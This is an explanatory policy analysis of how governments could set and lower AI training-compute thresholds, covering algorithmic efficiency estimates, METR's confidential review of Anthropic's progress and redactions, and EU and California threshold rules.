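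Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which was one of Kaplan's main objections to a limit based on it. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
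| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but o1 and o3 are more capable. METR likewise found that the rise in the capability index had not sped up as much as the fall in loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress does not show up as lower loss. He used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so he could calculate their losses himself. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models. If it does, a g derived from loss alone would leave out much of the progress.

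### Why two developers' losses do not compare

Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. It falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Kaplan said readers can compare the shapes of the two labs' curves but not their heights, because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Claude 1, for example, is not a better predictor than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though its published loss is far lower.

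Loss per token depends partly on the data, because some text, such as repetitive computer code, is easier to predict. It also depends on how a lab divides text into tokens. If the negative logarithms for a whole file add up to 1,000, the loss per token is 1 when the file is divided into 1,000 tokens and 1.25 when it is divided into 800 longer ones, even though the model predicts the file equally well.

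Anthropic's results resemble OpenAI's in one respect, which is that improvement sped up in 2026. Anthropic's loss had stayed at 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. Because the two companies used different data, the similar timing makes it less likely that OpenAI's acceleration is only an artefact of its test. It does not show how much of the change came from better algorithms and how much from bigger training runs.

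A common test would make developers' results comparable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily put together a shared dataset for all the leading developers. They worry more that developers would game the test. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require people with access to the training algorithms and data.

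In a threshold review, a developer could make its newest models look worse than they are to keep the estimate of g low. Kaplan points out that raising the pretraining loss would cost almost nothing, since customers don't pay for it. The developer could do this without harming the finished product, for instance by changing how it ends the pretraining run. Faking a poor capability score is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it has.

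### Public estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Outsiders can also estimate g from the whole public record of models. The best-known such study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, used results from hundreds of models and found that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, an average gain of about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, put models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

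Such studies estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, by measuring how much capability has grown and subtracting the growth that extra compute would explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the output growth that labour and capital don't explain.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations saved less than a factor of two. Together they saved less than a factor of ten, and other innovations from the literature saved less than another factor of ten, for a total gain of under 100-fold at small scale.

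Multiplying separate efficiency gains also exaggerates the total. The individual savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old baseline. An expert body that multiplied figures for separate innovations from published papers would make the same mistake.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to innovations that save more compute in larger runs. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to the transformers in use today. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate that the ratio was about 77 at the scale of leading models in 2017. This switch and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data together account for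 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The evidence for this is good at small scale but weaker beyond it. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the estimates for 2023 are long extrapolations. The 2024 study also tested whether gains changed with scale, and its statistical fit suggested that the effect was negligible. But that study had to separate several trends in results from models that differed in many ways at once, while the experiments compare algorithms directly.

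If they are right, it is hard to see the effect of algorithms from outside, because better algorithms and bigger runs arrived together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with an extreme model, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Algorithms better than the available compute can exploit are no help until compute catches up. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. Capability is then 10 × 10 = 100, and the usual method, which divides capability by compute, puts algorithmic quality at 10. Now T doubles to 20 and the algorithms stay the same. Capability rises to 400, and the usual method reports that algorithms have become twice as good. If instead A doubles and T stays at 10, capability does not change and the method finds no progress at all.

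Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period, so some of the progress outsiders measured over time may have come from scale. Measured progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can seem to improve exponentially when compared with one older algorithm and not at all when compared with another.

The falling-threshold formula divides the limit by the same g every year, however low the limit gets. If gains shrink at smaller scales, a g measured at 10^26 FLOP will be too high for runs of 10^24, and the limit will fall faster than the compute developers need. The ban would then cover weaker models than governments intended. It might also slow efficiency gains by keeping runs small.

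I don't expect governments to rely on that second effect, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers were scaling up, which may be why they invented algorithms that work best at large scale. Under a ban, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work at small scale, and we can't tell from past data how many they would find.

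### One pair of curves, several answers

Access to a developer's scaling curves would remove much of the guesswork, but reviewers would still have to decide how to interpret them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then trains a better one in 2026 with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

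The natural way for the company to calculate the gain is to use its 2025 scaling curve to find how much compute the old algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. If they would have needed 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 10^26 divided by the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the 2026 model, or about 3.3.

But this credits the new algorithms with savings they achieve only in a larger run. The company could instead ask how well the 2026 algorithms perform with the compute used in 2025, 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that performance, the gain is a factor of 2.5.

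Davidson prefers the second calculation because he wants to know how fast AI could improve if compute stopped growing. Governments setting a compute threshold have a slightly different question, which is how little compute is now enough to build last year's model. The review should therefore start from the 2025 model and estimate how much compute the new algorithms need to match it. That run would use less than 10^25 FLOP, so the gain should be smaller again. If the gain keeps changing with scale at the rate implied by Davidson's two figures, it is about 2.1.

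| Starting point | Gain in one year | Limit after two years, from 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 model | 3.3 | 9 × 10^23 |
| 2026 algorithms with 2025 compute | 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| The 2025 model | 2.1 | 2.3 × 10^24 |

The highest limit is about two and a half times the lowest, although the company has hidden nothing and every calculation is correct. A developer could truthfully quote whichever gain suited it, so the review would have to specify the calculation before asking for figures.

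Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from the first calculation. If so, a review that used 10 for g would set the limit too low. But he thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months and training compute grows little in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would resolve the question.

### What a review could rely on

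Published evidence is good enough for coarse decisions. Reviewers can calculate training compute fairly closely for open-weight models whose developers publish the parameter and token counts. For closed models, they can usually estimate it to within a factor of several. That accuracy would have been enough to warn governments that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might miss important models, which Anthropic's statement has now confirmed. Published evidence also clearly shows that efficiency improves several-fold every few years.

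It is much weaker on the exact size of a yearly cut. The averages of 2.5 and 6 from the two studies by Ho and his colleagues would produce limits that differ by a factor of almost six after two years. The studies cover different periods and measure capability differently, so a value in between would be no more reliable. Neither study shows how large the gains are at the scale of the threshold, or whether they have sped up since early 2026.

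Published evidence also cannot show which side of a threshold a closed model falls on, unless the model is far from the threshold or the developer says so. The disclosures of late 2026 helped, but they were voluntary, and each of the two companies that made them was arguing for a policy of its own. Neither company gave outsiders the training totals for individual models or the scaling curves needed to calculate g. METR has seen some of Anthropic's internal data, on terms that limited what it could publish.

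## METR's review of confidential data at Anthropic

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examine much of the evidence a compute review would use, including figures on training compute. METR was studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI contributed to that speed. It did not aim to estimate an efficiency factor or recommend a threshold, but it had to handle the same kind of data, under conditions that Anthropic had accepted.

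### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. The compute figures covered each domain separately, so METR probably knows how Anthropic divides its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

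Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic did give METR free tokens for using its models, and METR used most of them to analyse the data. METR also depended on Anthropic for its invitation, and this kind of dependence is subtler and harder to avoid. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason not to offend the company.

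The work was quick for an expert review. It took 11 weeks, compared with the 14 that the IPCC normally needs for its two rounds of comments, and METR published its assessment a week later. At the same rate, about a dozen people could examine five developers at once, if all five gave them access.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the uncertainty high and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is a judgement based on all the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes it to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

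The main published support for it comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other reasonable ways.

The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

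Access to unreleased models made some difference here. Mowshowitz points out that with released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models are inconsistent with that account, and recent additions raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the evidence changed their minds.

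METR is less sure why progress sped up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is below half. He uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

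Research compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. If AI doubles effective labour while research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the company also doubles research compute, the rate of progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and that METR, in its 80% figure, credits AI with some of what that compute achieved.

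Arguably, AI deserves some credit for the extra compute too, if that compute was worth buying only because AI had made the researchers more productive. The more important question for a compute threshold is what would happen if research compute stopped growing. A ban on large training runs would still let developers run as many small experiments as they can afford. If those experiments drive much of the progress, efficiency will keep rising under the ban, and the threshold will have to keep falling. Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict research compute.

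### From a rate of progress to an efficiency factor

METR's estimate of 1.9 combines the effects of more training compute and better algorithms, so reviewers could not use it directly as g. If they had a figure for the growth in training compute, they could calculate roughly what g the estimate implies.

Suppose that in the earlier period training compute grew fourfold a year and g was 3. Developers then gained as much capability each year as they would have from 4 × 3 = 12 times more compute with the old algorithms. Suppose also that the capability index rises by the same amount for each such twelvefold gain. If the index now rises r times as fast, the yearly gain is 12^r, and if training compute still grows fourfold, then

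g = 12^r / 4

| Rate of progress, r | Where it comes from | Efficiency factor g | Limit after one year, from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No acceleration | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 1.4 | All developers' models | 8 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 1.5 | Bottom of Anthropic's interval | 10 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 1.9 | Anthropic's central estimate | 28 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 2.8 | Top of Anthropic's interval | 263 | 3.8 × 10^23 |

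These values of g are illustrations, and the last one is hard to believe, but they show how much the uncertainty grows in the calculation. The two ends of the interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which looks fairly narrow for a question like this, give limits that differ by a factor of 25 after one year. Even the change from 1.7 to 1.9 that came with the newer internal models would raise g from 17 to 28.

The result depends just as heavily on training compute. If Anthropic's compute had grown sixteenfold over the year instead of fourfold, an r of 1.9 would give a g of only 7. METR saw the compute figures and could have worked out which case was closer to the truth, but its readers can't. Anthropic's December statement does make very large growth less likely for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

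Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI automating that research rather than growth in compute or other inputs. To apply this test, the company has to separate the effect of extra compute from everything else, and a threshold review would require much the same analysis.

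Governments would also have to decide whose efficiency the limit should be based on. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a certain kind of model, the relevant g is that of the most efficient developer, since one such model is enough to cause the harm. If a review averaged g over the industry, the limit would be too high for that developer. But a limit based on Anthropic's data would be stricter than necessary for less efficient developers, who would have to obey it without seeing the data.

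### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR used that right in the first paragraph of its report. The report also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table and notes in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions.

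A reader can therefore tell which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, including that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A threshold review would need that analysis to choose a g for the coming year, because the benchmark estimate, which METR could publish, describes only the past.

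METR's terms are better than the IPCC's in one respect, because METR tells readers what kind of evidence they are missing, while the IPCC's terms let unpublished sources go unmarked. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the sensitive information, so readers may learn little more about those than that something is missing.

Anthropic has not always given METR the same access or the same terms. For a pilot exercise in 2025, it shared drafts of a risk report both with and without redactions, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, which let METR see what other readers would lose. The three reviews of 2026 differed considerably:

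| Date of review | What METR could use | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic's February risk report and some non-public material | Internal tests, monitoring and survey responses that the report summarised |
| 20 October | The internal version of the August risk report | METR's review had no redactions |
| 5 November | The private August report, extensive internal data and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

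In May, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions, but the risk report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had never published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tried to indicate where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Even this limited access helped METR (2026) find, in its original review, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which readers of the summary would have had trouble noticing. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to support the claim of very low risk, but accepted the claim partly because its own later tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key domains.

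The October review gave Anthropic the most control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. But they had worked only from the internal risk report, without the deeper access Anthropic announced that month. They expected different terms in future.

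The review that gave Anthropic a veto was published without redactions, while the one with the deepest access lost most of its best evidence to them. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a developer that shares nothing sensitive has nothing to redact.

METR also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the four companies. METR could state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. However, that report was about misaligned agents, and a company can explain how it monitors its agents without helping its rivals train more efficiently. Reviewers of a compute threshold would ask all four companies for their scaling curves, which could help rivals do so, and would probably have to note more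 exceptions.

### The "factor of 2"

Anthropic's August risk report allows a direct comparison between what the public read and what METR read. The public version acknowledged that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) indicates that this speedup is relative to how fast the work would go without AI. METR's later estimate measures something different, because it compares recent progress with earlier progress.

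Anthropic was less confident in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

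METR was right about that. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so nobody could call it false, but a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was safely below 2, when the company thought it might be above. The omission mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

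A developer could make the same kind of statement about compute thresholds. It could truthfully report that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP when its best estimate was 9.8 × 10^25 and its accounting might be off by 10%. It could also report a g "below 6" when its engineers estimated 5.9 and thought 8 was plausible. If the true figure was 8 and the review adopted 6, the limit would be almost 1.8 times too high after two years. Reviewers who saw only the public statement would have no reason to ask how close the estimate was to the reported bound.

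METR could make this criticism because it had both versions, and Anthropic let it publish enough of the private one to explain the point. That is to Anthropic's credit, and it is some evidence that METR's dependence on invitations has not stopped it from criticizing the company. But the test was fairly mild, because Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's main conclusions. During the assessment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on the industry to slow down, and a finding of rapid progress supported his case. A threshold review might have to publish a finding that would stop a developer's next training run, and the developer would then have a much stronger reason to use its right to redact.

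### How much readers have to take on trust

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions more serious, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its accuracy, and they can't tell whether they would have interpreted the evidence differently.

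Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier. In Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she accepts that outside scientists will usually have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says they should not have to trust evaluators to judge difficult scientific questions correctly. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views. She was writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, and she spoke for herself, not for METR.

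Cotra gives several reasons for publication. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Scientists outside the companies have different incentives, but can't contribute much while they know so little. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. If a group investigated a company and published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether the investigation was careful, and companies could get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

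Her first reason works against publication when the evidence is about training efficiency, because rivals who copy a better training algorithm raise g, whereas copying a better way of monitoring AI agents makes everyone a little safer. Her other two reasons apply fully to a compute review. Tadepalli, an outsider, had enough published material to challenge METR's 80% and offer an alternative, but nobody outside can do the same for the analysis of bottlenecks.

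Cotra does not expect complete transparency. She allows for limited staff time and for redactions to protect intellectual property, and mentions that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods without publishing its prompts or code. That report came close to her standard, because a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. The Anthropic assessment falls well short of that standard. Cotra had not worked on it or seen the unredacted text, so when she wrote about it in November she was in much the same position as any other reader.

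Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information could accelerate other developers, is serious. It is also convenient, because the same secrecy protects the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a particular redaction. In October, Anthropic named compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information it could not share publicly. Seven weeks later, it published a ceiling on the training compute of most of its 2026 models. Some of what a developer withholds is evidently less dangerous to release than it first appears, or soon becomes so, but for now the developer decides when to release it.

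### Parliament asks for the full report

According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gave Anthropic a deadline on 27 November. It had until 4 December to hand over METR's unredacted report or justify each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Its head of UK and Ireland sent the reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She repeated the published reason for the redactions and added that the information was highly commercially sensitive, but did not go through the redactions individually. She accepted that they made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

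Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but did not think it prevented Anthropic from showing it to a committee privately. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced his concern that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

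Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's stated reason explains why it would not publish the evidence, but does little to explain why a few legislators could not read it under a duty of secrecy. The company might answer that a copy sent to Parliament is easier to leak than data that METR's staff consult on company equipment in its own offices. If so, it could offer the committee a reading room instead of sending a copy.

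Legislators may be able to do more than write letters. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should want to see the full report, and endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. An international expert body could not issue a subpoena unless governments gave it that power. Otherwise it would depend on the developer's consent, as METR did. A government that doubted the body's advice could then ask for the evidence and get the same answer Byrne got.

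## How existing AI bodies obtain their evidence

The European Commission has more power to obtain evidence than Byrne's committee. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require developers to supply information about their models. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission and California's Department of Technology are each responsible for reviewing a compute threshold that is already law. Two other bodies, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assess the science for governments and set no rules. The four bodies only partly fit, and California fits least, a pattern in which threshold reviewers see developers' confidential figures but work in private, while scientific bodies review their drafts openly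 but never see the figures.

### The EU's threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or becoming aware of meeting it. Developers allocate chips well before training, so the Act expects them to know in advance that a model will meet the threshold.

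A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by using evidence of its model's capabilities to show that the model poses no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users.

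Unlike the IPCC's rules, the right to contest gives developers a reason to show their data. But they will bring only evidence that their models are weaker than one would expect from their training compute. No developer gains by showing that its new model, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, is as capable as last year's model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even though a reviewer would need that evidence to justify a lower threshold.

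The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Article 51* lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission could also add further thresholds, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). It would do this by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. With an efficiency factor of 6 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six.

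Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because the Act is aimed at the most advanced models and more developers can now pass 10^25 FLOP with models that are far from the best. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold than California's.

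Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and expect between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. In their median forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

A relative threshold like this needs no efficiency factor, but it depends heavily on the compute used in the largest training run, which developers usually keep secret. If that run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold should be 3 × 10^25. If outsiders overestimated the run fourfold, as Nesov may have done with Anthropic's Opus 4 models, they would set the threshold at 1.2 × 10^26 and miss every model between the two figures. A relative threshold also wouldn't work for a ban on dangerous capabilities, because it would rise whenever somebody trained a larger model.

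The Commission has been slow to use its power. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. An internal note then listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. Lawmakers have since amended other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

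More data on efficiency would probably not have settled the matter. France and Germany were worried about their companies' costs, and they could not have learned anything about those from a better estimate of g.

### What the Commission and its experts may see

Annex XI of the Act lists what developers must document about a general-purpose model, including the training time and the computing resources used for training, for example as a number of FLOP. Developers must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, but they do not have to publish it or submit it routinely. When a developer notifies the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, the notification must include enough information to demonstrate this.

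The Commission can therefore learn the training compute of an individual model, which Anthropic's December statement did not give. With two or three such figures, it could correct the kind of error Nesov made.

However, Annex XI does not mention scaling curves, which a review would need to calculate g. The Commission may ask a developer for additional information, but only if it needs it to assess the developer's compliance with the Act. Estimating efficiency gains across the industry may not count as assessing compliance.

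The Act may offer another way to get the curves. It provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, and the panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its tasks. One of those tasks is to advise on the classification of models with systemic risk, so the panel could argue that it needs the curves to judge whether 10^25 FLOP is still the right threshold. A developer might well dispute this.

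Panel members must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests. Like everyone else who handles information under the Act, they must protect trade secrets. They are in effect cleared reviewers, who may see confidential evidence because they have accepted a duty of secrecy. This avoids the problem with the IPCC's access rule, because a rival's engineer could not register as a reviewer and ask for the curves.

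It may be hard to keep enough independent experts, because developers want to hire the people who understand training well enough to review it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's AI law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that several contributors have changed jobs since finishing the work. One writer has moved to Anthropic, another to the California agency that receives AI incident reports, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI.

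The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. Its draft rules covered access to source code, model weights and infrastructure, with confidentiality safeguards and criteria for the independence of outside experts, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The Commission has since adopted a regulation on these evaluations.

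Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that did not release a model for months could argue that the Commission had no power to evaluate it, and such models are the best evidence of recent efficiency gains.

The public would see very little of this evidence. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it must protect trade secrets. A listed model would not necessarily have used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, because the Commission might have designated it for other reasons. If the Commission proposed a new threshold, it would normally publish a draft for four weeks of comment. Outsiders could then criticise the number but not examine any confidential data behind it. METR could tell readers when a finding depended on redacted evidence,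 but the Act does not require the Commission to do so.

### The Joint Research Centre's work on training compute

The main study of the EU's threshold predates the Commission's enforcement powers, so it did not use them. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, assembled 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and they produced six studies. One of these, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), covers how to measure compute and when to change the threshold. Lennart Heim, who wrote the similarly titled paper with Koessler, is a co-author.

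The authors acknowledge that they had little evidence. Several companies had recently released reasoning models, but only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Much of their guidance therefore comes from limited data and "informal discussion with employees of AI companies". The IPCC would exclude such conversations as personal communications. The conversations may well have improved the study, but readers can't check them. The authors add that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

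The EU's advisers suggest using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They advise against using one to track a fixed level of capability, because efficiency gains make that increasingly difficult. This is a problem for proposals to lower a ban's compute threshold as algorithms improve, since that threshold would have to track a fixed level of capability. The advice doesn't rule out a falling threshold, but it suggests that a reviewer would need much better evidence than the advisers had.

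Their ideas on measurement are easier to reuse. One is to calculate training compute both from the chips and from the model's size and training data, then compare the results. Suppose a developer declares 4 × 10^25 FLOP based on its chip records, but the model has 200 billion active parameters and trained on 60 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^13, or 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At least one input must be wrong, or the chip records must leave out part of the training.

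This would catch honest mistakes and careless lies. A determined developer could adjust both sets of records until they agreed, so reviewers would also want figures from whoever supplied the chips. Comparing records of a declared run cannot reveal undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues discuss whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters for those cases.

By default, they would count all computation that contributes directly to updating a deployed model's parameters, with exceptions only on stated criteria. They would also have the Commission review the threshold regularly, but they don't think science alone can determine when to update a threshold or which models it should cover. An expert body could estimate g, but governments would still have to choose the capability at which the ban begins.

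The Joint Research Centre and invited reviewers read the drafts, and the AI Office gave input. This was a normal expert review, much narrower than the IPCC's. The experts also contributed to the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, on which the Commission did hold a public consultation.

### California's yearly review

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The bill does not mention synthetic data, which the EU counts. If a developer spent 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic training data, it could report 9.5 × 10^25 in California and stay below the threshold. Including the synthetic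 data would bring the total to 1.15 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. The Department must assess recent evidence, take account of similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. Under the law, the definitions should preferably be simple, let developers know early whether they are covered, and be verifiable by outsiders.

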